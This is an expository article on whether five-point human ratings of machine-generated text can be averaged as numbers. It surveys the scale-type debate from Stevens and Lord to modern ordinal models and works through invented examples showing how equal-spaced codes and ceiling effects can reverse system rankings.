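# Averaging five-point ratings of text: when ordered categories can be treated as numbers, and what the average hides

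## How verbal ratings of text become system averages

Natural language generation is the use of computer programs to produce ordinary text, such as summaries, translations, answers to questions, and dialogue. Researchers have long compared these programs by asking people to rate their output. A rater reads each text and picks one of five ordered answers, such as "poor" or "very good". The researcher then replaces each answer with a number from 1 to 5, averages the numbers for each program, and ranks the programs from highest average to lowest.

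This practice is newer than the field itself. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, found no structured quantitative test in any of the 25 papers from the field's specialist conference in 1990. Some researchers were collecting human ratings by 2000. By 2010, most researchers who asked people to judge generated text either used Likert scales, which include the five-point rating, or had people rank the texts. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview, still describes a five-point quality rating as a common approach.

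### The question and its five answers

*SurveyWeave* (2026) presents a system that writes surveys of research literature. Three AI researchers read the surveys as PDFs, one at a time, and answered one required question about how useful each would be to a researcher new to the topic. The top answer, worth 5, was "Excellent", explained as "I'd point someone new to this topic straight to it." The next, worth 4, was "Good", for a survey that is accurate and well organized but "mostly summarizes papers without much insight". A rater can tell from these descriptions that the first answer is higher than the second, but not by how much.

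Other studies use simpler labels. *Beyond correlation* (2024) gives "very good, good, fair, poor, very poor" as a typical set for text quality. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, reanalysed fluency ratings in which 1 meant "not fluent at all" and 5 meant "very fluent". A similar question about naturalness might be "How natural does this text sound?", with answers from "very unnatural" to "very natural".

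*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) calls naturalness an underspecified concept, because impressions of it depend on the context and on the listener. It adds that papers often report "naturalness" when the question put to listeners used different words. Ratings of written text probably have the same problem, so readers of a naturalness average should check what the raters were asked.

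A single question with a short list of ordered answers is called a Likert item. Strictly speaking, the answers to a Likert item express agreement with a statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but many researchers also use the name for ratings of quality or naturalness. A Likert scale is a set of several Likert items about one attribute, whose answers the researcher sums or averages for each respondent. If a reader answers three items about the clarity of a text by choosing the fourth, fifth and third categories, the reader's score on the clarity scale is 12, or 4.0 as an average. The psychologist Rensis Likert, after whom the scale is named, prescribed combining answers in this way.

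Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) explain in *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* why the difference matters. A respondent sees all the items of a Likert scale together, with the same labels, and presumably reads those labels the same way each time. This partly justifies adding up one person's answers. It doesn't justify averaging a single item over many people, because one rater may see a large step between "agree" and "strongly agree" where another sees a small one. Comparing text generators usually requires averaging over many people.

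### From a category to a code

A category's code is the number the researcher assigns to it. A gap is the difference between the codes of two neighbouring categories, so the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have four gaps, each equal to 1.

Whether those gaps mean anything depends on the kind of scale. Most psychology students learn S. S. Stevens's four "levels of measurement": nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio (Williams, 2021, *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*). Ordinal and interval scales are the two that matter for ratings. An ordinal scale gives the order of its values but not the distances between them. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the winner may have won by a second or by an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, because the step from 10 to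 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30.

The five verbal answers to a rating question form an ordinal scale. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) illustrates this with a satisfaction question. A researcher could relabel its five levels A to E, or 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, without losing information, because these labels preserve the order the rater supplied. The researcher adds the equal spacing by numbering the levels 1 to 5.

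Howcroft and Rieser use a six-point fluency scale to show what equal spacing implies. Treating the scale as an interval scale assumes that "very disfluent" is as far from "disfluent" as "slightly disfluent" is from "slightly fluent". Few people would make this claim about their own use of the words unprompted, and nobody asks the raters to make it.

Changing the range of the numbers does not remove the assumption that the categories are equally spaced. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) collected 117 comparisons between a new model and its best competitor, from 41 conference papers from 2019, and converted all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 to analyse them together. On this scale, the five categories of a 1-to-5 item become 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which are still equally spaced.

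### From codes to an average and a ranking

Two invented text generators, A and B, make the remaining steps concrete. Each receives 100 ratings on the same five-point quality item.

| Category (code) | Ratings of A | Ratings of B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Very poor (1) | 0 | 10 |
| Poor (2) | 10 | 5 |
| Fair (3) | 30 | 20 |
| Good (4) | 50 | 35 |
| Very good (5) | 10 | 30 |
| **Average of the codes** | **3.6** | **3.7** |

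To get a system average, the researcher multiplies each code by the number of ratings in its category, adds up the products and divides by the total number of ratings:

- A: (1 × 0 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 30 + 4 × 50 + 5 × 10) / 100 = 360 / 100 = 3.6
- B: (1 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 35 + 5 × 30) / 100 = 370 / 100 = 3.7

B therefore ranks first. Speech researchers call this average the mean opinion score, and Cooper and colleagues warn against reading it as an absolute grade. They argue that a single score is not meaningful in isolation, and that scores from separate listening tests are not comparable because the context of each test biases the answers. In the example, 3.6 and 3.7 are informative only when compared with each other.

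Studies often have an extra averaging step because several people may rate the same text. If three raters choose categories 3, 4 and 4, the text gets 3.67, a value that none of them could have chosen. When every text has the same number of ratings, averaging first over raters and then over texts gives the same result as averaging all the ratings at once. When some texts have more ratings than others, the two results can differ, and a paper should state which one it reports.

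### How common the practice is

In the most direct count of the practice, now seven years old, Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences on text generation. Of these, 37 used what Amidei and colleagues classed as Likert scales, and 48 used other rating scales. Five points was the most common length in both groups, with 23 papers in the first and 31 in the second.

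| How the papers treated the ratings | Likert scales | Other rating scales |
|---|---:|---:|
| As interval data | 31 | 37 |
| As ordinal data | 6 | 8 |
| Impossible to tell | 0 | 3 |
| **All papers** | **37** | **48** |

Researchers treated the ratings as interval data in 68 of the 85 papers (80%) and gave a reason in only three of those. They used a Likert scale as a summed set of items in only one of the 37 Likert papers. In the other 36, they analysed the items one by one, so what they called a Likert scale was a Likert item.

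Amidei and colleagues classified each paper by the statistics it used. They counted a paper as "interval" if its statistics were parametric, meaning methods such as the t-test that calculate with means and variances, and as "ordinal" if they were not. The count therefore shows which kind of statistics researchers used, but not how many of them believed that the categories were evenly spaced. Amidei and colleagues doubted that most researchers were aware of the controversy.

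*Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019), a second survey from the same year, examined papers from two conferences held in 2018. It found the five-point format in 14 papers and preference judgements in 10. Fluency, naturalness and quality were among the most frequent criteria. Papers that stated how many ratings measured each criterion usually used only one, which leaves nothing to sum into a scale.

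Nobody seems to have recounted in 2025 or 2026 how often text-generation papers treat ratings as interval data. The newer surveys count evaluation formats instead. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts. Likert formats appeared in 22% of the papers, numeric scales in 21%, pairwise comparisons in 22% and yes-or-no judgements in 26%. These shares overlap because a paper could use more than one format. Fewer than one paper in ten gave a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval for its human ratings. A reader comparing averages of 3.7 and 3.6 in this literature will therefore seldom learn how much either might change with different raters or texts.

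Human ratings of every kind have also become less common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods of 3,334 papers published from 2020 to 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over those years, while the share in which a language model judged the output rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. Reiter also sees human evaluation itself shifting from Likert-type ratings towards knowledgeable readers who mark specific problems in a text. Researchers still average ratings, though. To check one step of their own work, Yang and colleagues had two annotators rate it from 1 ("wrong") to 5 ("perfect"), and reported averages of 4.45 and 4.81.

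A recent count of interval treatment is available only in a neighbouring field, human-computer interaction, which studies how people use technology. Syiem and Velloso sampled 94 papers from that field's main conference in 2024 and identified 527 statistical tests on ordinal data. By their count, 319 of these, about 61%, relied on distances between categories. Of the 319, 165 were parametric. The other 154 were tests generally considered safe for ordinal data, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. Amidei and colleagues would have classed such tests as "ordinal", so their 80% may be slightly low, though the non-parametric tests they met most often don't subtract ratings.

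The 61% figure does not apply to text generation. It is a share of tests, whereas Amidei and colleagues counted papers. Syiem and Velloso also excluded papers that gave only summary statistics, such as a table of averages.

Some recent papers treat the same ratings as both numbers and ordered categories. *The Daily Dose* (2026), a study of automated clinical summaries, averaged the codes of several items into a score for each domain, as Likert intended, and then used non-parametric tests because Likert data are ordinal. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026) reported means alongside tests the researchers considered suitable for ordinal data. It also gave Cohen's d, the difference between two means in units of standard deviation, while "acknowledging that d incorrectly assumes interval data". This is more candid than most of what Amidei and colleagues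 found, but it also casts doubt on the averages the paper reports.

### What a lead of 0.1 depends on

Seventy of A's 100 ratings fall in the same categories as seventy of B's, so only the other thirty affect the difference between their averages. For A, these are five ratings of "poor", ten of "fair" and fifteen of "good", and their codes add up to 100. For B, they are ten ratings of "very poor" and twenty of "very good", which add up to 110. Divided over 100 ratings, the ten-point difference makes B's average 0.1 higher than A's.

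None of the raters said that twenty very good texts make up for ten very poor ones, or that the step from "very poor" to "poor" is worth the same as the step from "good" to "very good". *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that a rater may feel that one step is larger than another. With different gaps between the codes, A can have the higher average. Statisticians have argued for decades over whether it is legitimate to average such codes at all. In this example, the question is what must be true of the raters, the categories and the codes for 3.7 against 3.6 to mean that B is better.

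## Whether ordered categories may be averaged

Psychologists and statisticians have disagreed since the 1940s about whether ordered categories may be averaged. Most of them had test scores and questionnaires in mind, but their arguments carry over to ratings of text, because those ratings also give only an order.

### A rule about recoding

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation can be measured. After seven years of debate the members still disagreed, mainly over the meaning of "measurement". Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, and then asking what each kind of rule lets a researcher do with the numerals.

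To build an interval scale, a researcher must be able to tell whether two differences are equal, not only which of two objects has more of the attribute. Rating studies usually have no step for checking whether differences are equal.

Each type of scale allows certain recodings that lose no information. On an interval scale, the researcher may replace every code *x* with *a* + *bx*, where *a* is any number and *b* is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such recoding, with *a* = 32 and *b* = 1.8. An ordinal scale allows any recoding that keeps the order. Stevens counted a statistic as appropriate for a scale only if it is invariant under every recoding the scale allows.

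Comparisons of averages meet this condition on an interval scale. If every *x* becomes *a* + *bx*, an average *m* becomes *a* + *bm*. The difference between two averages is multiplied by *b*, which is positive, so the same system still has the higher average. On an ordinal scale, the order of the averages can change, as the two invented generators A and B show.

| Codes, from "very poor" to "very good" | Average of A | Average of B | Leader |
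|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | B |
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 65 | 67.5 | B |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | 13.6 | 15.2 | B |
| 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | Neither |
| −1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | A |

All five codings keep the order of the categories. Only the second has the form *a* + *bx*, so it had to leave B ahead. Squaring the codes happens to leave B ahead too, but lowering the code for "very poor" from 1 to −1 puts A ahead. The median category is "good" for both systems under every coding, so the median satisfies the rule but does not distinguish A from B.

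Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord’s statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain why codings that nobody would think of using still matter to a researcher. Suppose boys do significantly better than girls on a mathematics test whose scores only rank the students. If the researcher squares the scores, the difference may no longer be significant. Both sets of scores represent the order equally well, so the finding depends on a choice that the researcher made arbitrarily and probably never mentioned.

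Stevens was milder than this rule suggests. He admitted that most of the scales psychologists used widely and effectively were ordinal, and that, strictly, nobody should calculate means and standard deviations from them. But he saw "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for calculating them anyway, because it often led to fruitful results, and he thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose. He warned that such means are wrong to the extent that the steps between categories are unequal. Researchers have since measured the steps between common rating labels.

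Later writers turned the rule into a prohibition. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) describes textbooks with a chart inside the back cover for looking up the "appropriate" test for each type of scale. Some statistical programs would not run an analysis until the user declared a scale type that allowed it.

### Football numbers

The best-known attack on the rule came from Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Test Scores* (1952), he set out to dispel what he called a "libel" on test scores and on most of the statistical work done with them. The following year, he made the case as a comic story in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953).

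A retired professor uses a vending machine to sell two-digit cloth numbers to football players. The numbers only identify players for the television audience, so they do not even have a meaningful order. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. The professor has heard that someone tampered with the machine and consults a statistician.

The statistician calculates that all the numbers first put into the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The mean of the freshmen's 1,600 numbers is 50.3, which is 4.0 lower. The standard error for a sample of that size is 16.0/√1,600, or 0.4, so the difference is 10 standard errors. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a population of any shape, puts the probability of a difference of more than *c* standard errors at less than 1/*c*². The freshmen's result therefore had a probability below 0.01 if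 the machine was fair. When the professor protests that nobody may add football numbers, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". The professor then draws more than a billion samples of 1,600 from the reshuffled numbers, and only two have means that far from 54.3.

Opponents of Stevens have cited the story ever since as a counterexample in which a forbidden calculation leads to a sensible conclusion. James Townsend and Gregory Ashby, whom Gaito (1986) named as champions of Stevens's side, rejected it. In Zand Scholten and Borsboom's summary, they replied that anyone can perform the calculation, but that its result does not refer to the empirical world. This reply goes too far, because the statistician did learn something about the world when he found that the freshmen's numbers were probably not a random draw from the original stock.

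Zand Scholten and Borsboom have a better answer. The numbers are nominal as names for players, but the statistician is asking how strongly the machine favours low numbers, and that bias forms an interval scale. Drawing alternately from a machine with a mean of 40 and one with a mean of 60 gives a combined mean of 50, much as mixing equal amounts of water at 40 and 60 degrees gives water at 50. A mean is therefore a proper statistic for bias under the rule that the story was supposed to refute.

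Lord seems to have accepted part of this. In a 1954 follow-up, he recommended nonparametric statistics to anyone who wants an unambiguous conclusion about a property that is at best ordinal. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found only three citations of the follow-up, although nearly everyone in the debate cites the original story.

In a rating study, the vending machine corresponds to the whole process that produces the ratings, including the generator, prompts, raters and question. A difference in average codes can show that this process gives different results for A and B. It does not by itself show that B's texts are better, just as the freshmen's low numbers were no evidence that they played badly.

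### Whether the scale type depends on the question

Velleman and Wilkinson accept that scale types are a useful idea, but deny that they are fixed properties of data. Their main example is a raffle at a reception, where guests received consecutively numbered tickets starting at 1. Guests interpreted the winning number, 126, in three ways, all of them correct. One guest compared it with her own ticket, treating it as a name. She then looked around and doubted that 126 people were present, treating it as a count. One of the two statisticians, holding ticket 56, realized that he had arrived too early to win, using only the order of the numbers.

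Velleman and Wilkinson also draw on the statistician John Tukey, who pointed out that real measurements seldom fit a scale type exactly. For example, an instrument with a small calibration error that varies along its range doesn't give a true interval scale. If analysts had to treat its readings as merely ordinal, they would lose much of the information and could not ask whether two groups are equally variable. Velleman and Wilkinson further argue against the prohibition because "forbidden" statistics have often produced results that were scientifically meaningful and useful for decisions.

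This argument is convincing against charts that prescribe which statistical test to use, but it gives less support to averaging ratings. The guest could read 126 as a count because she knew how the organizers had handed out the tickets. A researcher who reads the difference between 3.7 and 3.6 as an amount of naturalness needs similar knowledge of how raters move from one category to the next, which printing 1 to 5 beside the labels doesn't provide. Velleman and Wilkinson themselves recommend that analysts who have reached a conclusion ask what type of scale it requires and whether it is reasonable to expect that of the data.

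### Computing a mean, testing it, and learning about quality

Much of the quarrel comes from running together three separate claims about an average such as 3.7.

One is that a researcher can compute it. This is arithmetic, and nobody disputes it.

Another claim is that a statistical test on the averages is valid, meaning that it gives false positives no more often than it should. This depends on how the researcher chose the texts and raters, whether the ratings are independent, how many there are and how they are distributed. Williams notes that the assumptions behind statistical analyses rarely include a level of measurement, although the level can affect whether the other assumptions hold. Gaito (1980), in *Measurement Scales and Statistics*, called the supposed link between scale types and tests an old misconception. Lord's side is largely right on this point.

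The remaining claim, that a higher average means better text, depends on how the codes are spaced. Suppose A and B each receive 10,000 independent ratings, in the same proportions as before. With codes 1 to 5, B's average is higher by 0.1, which is 6.8 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With "very poor" recoded as −1, A's average is higher by 0.1, which is 5.3 standard errors. Both tests correctly detect a difference between average codes, but they can't both show which system writes better, and more ratings would not resolve the disagreement.

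In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) describes the missing step as going from a statistical hypothesis to a research hypothesis. In the paper's main example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, and the difference is statistically significant on a t-test. The executive can conclude that men and women answer the question differently, but needs further assumptions or data to conclude that their satisfaction differs or that productive women are more likely to leave.

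Mayo-Wilson shows that inference from averaged codes is mathematically valid if the attribute has an interval structure and the codes are a legitimate scale for it, but that some conclusions need less. For example, if every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on the other, the finishing places are enough to conclude that the first team has the faster average time. Similarly, if one system has a larger share of its ratings above every category boundary, it has the higher average under every coding that keeps the categories in order.

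An average can change more in one group than in another even when the quality it is meant to measure changes less. Mayo-Wilson illustrates this with an argument that the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus made in 1978. The rate at which people recall a list falls over time by about 0.25 in one group and by only 0.08 in another. If recall rises with memory strength along a curve, the second group may still have lost more memory strength, 0.3 compared with 0.2 in the first. Similarly, if a new model raises the average naturalness rating by 0.4 in dialogue and 0.2 in summaries, the same objection applies to the claim that it improved naturalness more in dialogue.

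### Likert's defence of the codes 1 to 5

Rensis Likert faced the spacing problem before Stevens named the four types of scale. In his 1932 monograph, *A Technique for the Measurement of Attitudes*, he scored questionnaires in two ways and compared the results.

Likert compared two ways of assigning numbers to the categories. The more laborious way calculated them from the distribution of answers, assuming that attitudes follow a normal, or bell-shaped, curve in the population. If 5% of people choose the lowest category, they occupy the lowest 5% of the curve, and the category's code is their average position, in standard deviations from the mean. The simpler way was to number the categories 1 to 5. Both gave respondents nearly the same relative scores, so Likert saw little reason to do the extra work. Later accounts usually put the correlation between the two sets of scores at 0.99.

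Applying the normal-curve method to the 200 ratings of A and B together gives these codes:

| Category | Share of the 200 ratings | Simple code | Normal-curve code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very poor | 5% | 1 | −2.06 |
| Poor | 7.5% | 2 | −1.37 |
| Fair | 25% | 3 | −0.69 |
| Good | 42.5% | 4 | 0.23 |
| Very good | 20% | 5 | 1.40 |

B still leads, with an average of 0.09 against −0.09. Across the 200 ratings, the two sets of codes correlate at 0.99, the same figure as in the accounts of Likert's comparison. Yet the step from "good" to "very good" is 1.17, while the step from "poor" to "fair" is 0.68. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore not evidence that the categories are evenly spaced.

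A high correlation between two sets of codes also doesn't guarantee that they give the same ranking. Across the same ratings, the codes −1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate at 0.96 with the codes 1 to 5, yet they put A ahead of B, reversing their order. Likert was comparing the total scores of individual people, whose attitudes differed widely. Small changes in scoring hardly change the order of such people, but they can more easily reverse the order of two generators that are only 0.1 apart.

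The normal curve is also an assumption, so agreement between the two methods can't show that either has found the true distances between categories. This assumption would be awkward in a text-generation study because the researcher decides which systems to include. Adding a third generator that writes many very poor texts would change the share of ratings in each category, and therefore the normal-curve codes.

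### Single items and summed scales

The dispute resurfaced in medical education, where researchers rely heavily on questionnaires. Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales*, objected to treating answers to such questionnaires as interval data and noted that the practice had long been controversial. Kuzon and colleagues had called parametric analysis of ordinal data the first of the "seven deadly sins of statistical analysis", while Knapp had seen some merit in the view that sample size and distribution matter more than the level of measurement. Knapp's point is about when a test is valid, so it could be correct even if the average does not measure the attribute.

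Carifio and Perla (2008) replied in the same journal that the critics were confusing items with scales. They argued that the answers to each item can be ordinal and still produce interval data when combined into a scale, just as molecules have properties that their atoms lack.

Geoff Norman, another researcher in medical education, defended parametric tests in 2010. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* (2013) summarizes his evidence from real and simulated data that such tests tend to give about the right answer even when the data violate their assumptions badly. That evidence concerns error rates, but Norman also made a conceptual argument close to Carifio and Perla's. Teachers treat the number of correct answers on a multiple-choice exam as a quantity, although each answer is only right or wrong, and he thought researchers could treat a sum of many Likert items the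 same way.

This argument has some merit. A sum of ten five-point items runs from 10 to 50, so it separates people more finely than one item can. If some items are easier to agree with than others, a wide step on one item may coincide with a narrow step on another, so that some of the unevenness in step width cancels out.

Addition alone doesn't create equal distances, though. A respondent who answers two items with 1 and 4 gets the same total as one who answers with 2 and 3. These totals stand for equal amounts of the attribute only if the step from 1 to 2 on the first item is as large as the step from 3 to 4 on the second. If the lowest step is unusually large on every item, the sum will keep that distortion. The analogy with molecules shows that a whole can have a property its parts lack, but whether a particular questionnaire comes close to an interval scale has to be checked with its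 own data.

Even if the defence succeeds for summed scales, it doesn't apply to a study that asks only one question, such as "How natural does this text sound?", because there are no other items to add. In their count, Amidei and colleagues found that text generation studies usually have this design.

Averaging hundreds of ratings has some of the same benefits as summing items. The average can take many more values than a single rating, and with enough independent ratings a t-test is usually reliable. Differences between raters also tend to cancel when they run in opposite directions, but uneven spacing between categories doesn't cancel if most raters share it. If people generally see a larger step from "very unnatural" to "unnatural" than from "natural" to "very natural", equally spaced codes distort the average, and collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise without removing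 the distortion.

To use the defence properly, a researcher would have to write several items about naturalness, check that they concern one attribute, and sum each rater's answers for each text. Even then, the researcher would need evidence that the totals are equally spaced.

### Codes as declared values

Averaging has another defence, which gives up the idea that the codes measure anything. The researcher simply decides how much each category should count.

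Football leagues openly choose the numbers they assign to ordered categories. A win, a draw and a loss have an order but no natural distances between them. The English league gave two points for a win until 1981 and has given three since then, to encourage attacking play, with one for a draw throughout. The points are a policy rather than a measurement of what a win is worth, and the final table shows which team did best under that policy.

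Velleman and Wilkinson quote a similar argument from the psychologist Louis Guttman. He thought analysts should state a loss function, a rule for how bad each kind of error is, and choose the calculation that minimizes the loss, rather than ask which calculations the data permit. Guttman was writing about fitting models, but the same approach suits ratings. If a bad text does more harm than a good one does good, the numbers assigned to the categories should reflect that.

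On this reading, with codes 1 to 5, a "very poor" text scores three points less than a "good" one and a "very good" text scores one point more, so three very good texts make up for one very poor text. A hospital that plans to send automated summaries to patients might find this much too lenient and set the code for "very poor" at −1, so that five very good texts are needed to make up for one very poor text. A company whose editors discard every bad draft might care mostly about the number of very good ones and raise the top code.

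The recoding objection is then much weaker, because changing the codes replaces one set of priorities with another rather than redescribing the same attribute. A study that adopts the codes 1 to 5 on these terms can report that B scored higher than A and test whether the lead is larger than chance would explain, but it can't report that B is more natural by 0.1. A second study with other codes might rank A first even if the two studies agreed on every fact.

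The researcher has to choose the codes before seeing the results and give a reason for them. Otherwise, someone who prefers A could choose codes afterwards that favour it, such as −1 for very poor texts. The usual codes also need a reason, because spacing them equally is a choice about how much each category should count. Publishing the number of ratings in each category helps, because readers with other priorities can then calculate their own scores.

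A declared score may also predict something that people care about. Mayo-Wilson accepts this defence from psychologists who study recall rates without claiming anything about memory strength, provided that the rates predict performance on other important tasks. For generated text, the equivalent would be evidence that readers are more likely to finish, trust or keep using the output of systems with higher averages. The average would then be useful for predicting those responses even if the categories are unevenly spaced, and others could check the evidence for Stevens's "pragmatic sanction".

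## From perceived quality to a category: the threshold model and the errors it predicts

A rater who reads a generated text forms an impression of it, which can vary by small degrees, and then chooses one of only five categories. Using the standard statistical model of this choice, we can specify the impressions that two systems' texts make, calculate the ratings they would receive, and check whether the better system gets the higher average. It usually does, and when it doesn't, uneven gaps between the categories are only one possible reason.

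### From a continuous impression to five answers

The ordered-probit model is an ordinal model. It predicts the probability of each category and uses only the order of the categories. A t-test or linear regression on the codes is a metric model, because it treats the codes as measured quantities. Most of the work on ordinal models described here comes from psychology, but *Latent-variable modeling of ordinal outcomes in language data analysis* (Sönning, Krug, Vetter and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach in linguistics.

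In the threshold model, a rater forms a continuous impression of a text's quality, called latent quality, before choosing a category. Latent quality varies across texts and raters. The model assumes that latent quality for each system's texts follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄ (tau), divide the latent scale into five intervals. An impression below τ₁ leads to the answer "very poor", one between τ₁ and τ₂ to "poor", and so on up to "very good" for anything above τ₄. The thresholds must be in increasing order but need not be equally spaced.

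The remaining ingredient is the cumulative normal function, Φ (capital phi). Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *z*. Half of the distribution lies below its mean, so Φ(0) = 0.5, and Φ(−1) is about 0.16. To use Φ for a particular system, the researcher expresses each threshold as a number of standard deviations from that system's mean, (τₖ − μ)/σ. The probability of a category is then the share of impressions below its upper threshold minus the share below its lower threshold:

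P(category *k*) = Φ((τₖ − μ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − μ)/σ)

Here *k* runs from 1 to 5. The lowest category has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one, so τ₀ is minus infinity, where Φ is 0, and τ₅ is plus infinity, where Φ is 1.

The latent scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to fix two values. Setting τ₁ to 1.5 and τ₄ to 4.5, halfway between neighbouring codes, makes latent means easy to compare with ordinary averages. Another option is to set one system's latent mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The model predicts the same ratings either way.

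The model also assumes that the thresholds are the same for every system. This is reasonable if the same raters see the same labels throughout. Some raters are more severe than others, but mixed-effects versions of the model allow for that.

The ordered-probit model is parametric because it assumes a normal distribution, but it is not metric, because it doesn't treat the codes as quantities. Syiem and Velloso complain that researchers often confuse the two terms, and so argue about whether a test assumes a distribution when the real concern is whether it treats the codes as quantities.

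### Higher latent quality, lower average

Two more invented systems, C and D, show how the model works. Both have thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. C has a latent mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its texts are consistently good. D has a higher latent mean, 4.8, but its standard deviation is 2, so its texts range from excellent to bad.

For example, D's share of "good" ratings is the share of its impressions that lie between 3.5 and 4.5. The upper threshold is (4.5 − 4.8)/2 = −0.15 standard deviations from D's mean, and 44% of the impressions lie below it. The lower threshold is at −0.65, with 26% below it, so 18% of D's ratings are "good".

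| | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latent mean (μ) | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Latent standard deviation (σ) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Very poor (1) | 0% | 5% |
| Poor (2) | 0% | 8% |
| Fair (3) | 2% | 13% |
| Good (4) | 48% | 18% |
| Very good (5) | 50% | 56% |
| **System average** | **4.48** | **4.13** |

D has the higher latent quality, but C's average rating is 0.35 higher. With 100 independent ratings of each system, this difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so someone running a t-test would usually conclude that C is significantly better.

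This happens because the scale stops at 5. Uneven gaps can't explain it, since the thresholds are exactly 1 apart and so are the codes. Impressions of 5 and 8 both lie above the last threshold, so both are recorded as "very good". If the categories continued in both directions, with thresholds at 5.5, 6.5 and so on, the averages would equal the latent means, 4.5 for C and 4.8 for D. Stopping at 5 lowers D's average by 0.69 and C's by only 0.02. D's average falls more because its wide spread puts many texts far above the last threshold, while its bad texts still receive low codes that pull the average down.

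The reversal in this example requires both the ceiling and the unequal spread. If both systems had a standard deviation of 0.5, D would lead by 4.72 to 4.48, and if both had a standard deviation of 2, it would lead by 4.13 to 3.97. D would also lead if the systems kept their different spreads but had latent means of 3.0 and 3.3, in the middle of the scale, where their averages would be 3.00 and 3.21. Near the bottom of the scale, a wide spread raises the average instead, because the lowest category limits how far very bad texts can pull it down.

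Ratings of text can cluster near the top of the scale. *Introduction to Ordinal Models*, a university course chapter, uses data from 202 people who read health information and rated how well they understood it from 1 to 9. About 69% of the ratings were 7, 8 or 9. A system that fills slots in prewritten sentences might resemble C, with text that is rarely bad or impressive, while a more ambitious system that sometimes fails badly might resemble D.

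An ordinal model can tell C and D apart because the share of ratings in each category depends on the spread as well as the mean. For C, the four thresholds lie 6, 4, 2 and 0 standard deviations below the mean. Each step of 1 on the latent scale therefore equals 2 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.5. For D, the thresholds lie 1.65, 1.15, 0.65 and 0.15 standard deviations below the mean. Each step is half a standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 2. The top threshold, 4.5, is exactly at C's mean and 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.3 points, below D's, which puts the means at 4.5 and 4.8. Real ratings are noisier, so software finds the values that best fit all the shares.

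Applying the same evenly spaced thresholds to the ratings of A and B, the systems with averages of 3.6 and 3.7, gives latent means of about 3.6 and 3.9. B's lead grows from 0.1 to roughly 0.3 because 30 of its 100 ratings are in the top category, compared with 10 of A's.

### Three kinds of error

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, made the best-known case that such errors are a practical danger. They began by searching three leading psychology journals, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, for articles that mentioned "Likert". They found that every one that analysed ordinal data had used a metric model. *Ordinal Models*, workshop slides by the psychologist Matti Vuorre, puts the number of articles at 68.

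Liddell and Kruschke showed three ways in which a metric model can go wrong. A false alarm is a difference in averages without a difference in latent means. A miss is a difference in latent means that doesn't appear in the averages. In an inversion, the averages rank the groups in the opposite order from the latent means. The central figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018) plots the average of the codes against the latent mean for several spreads, and readers can see all three errors in the distance between the curves.

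C is the comparison for all three. The other systems below each have a standard deviation of 2, and the thresholds are unchanged.

| Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | System average | Error when compared with C |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 4.5 (C) | 0.5 | 4.48 | |
| 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 | False alarm |
| 5.6 | 2 | 4.48 | Miss |
| 4.8 (D) | 2 | 4.13 | Inversion |

The miss is striking, because a latent advantage of 1.1, more than the width of a whole category, disappears from the averages.

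Liddell and Kruschke found the same errors in interactions. A claim that a new model improved dialogue more than summaries, for example, is a claim about an interaction. A ceiling can produce a false interaction even when all the spreads are equal. Suppose every standard deviation is 1 and the model raises latent quality by 0.3 for both dialogue and summaries. If latent quality starts at 3.0 for dialogue and 4.5 for summaries, the average rating rises by 0.29 for dialogue but only 0.19 for summaries.

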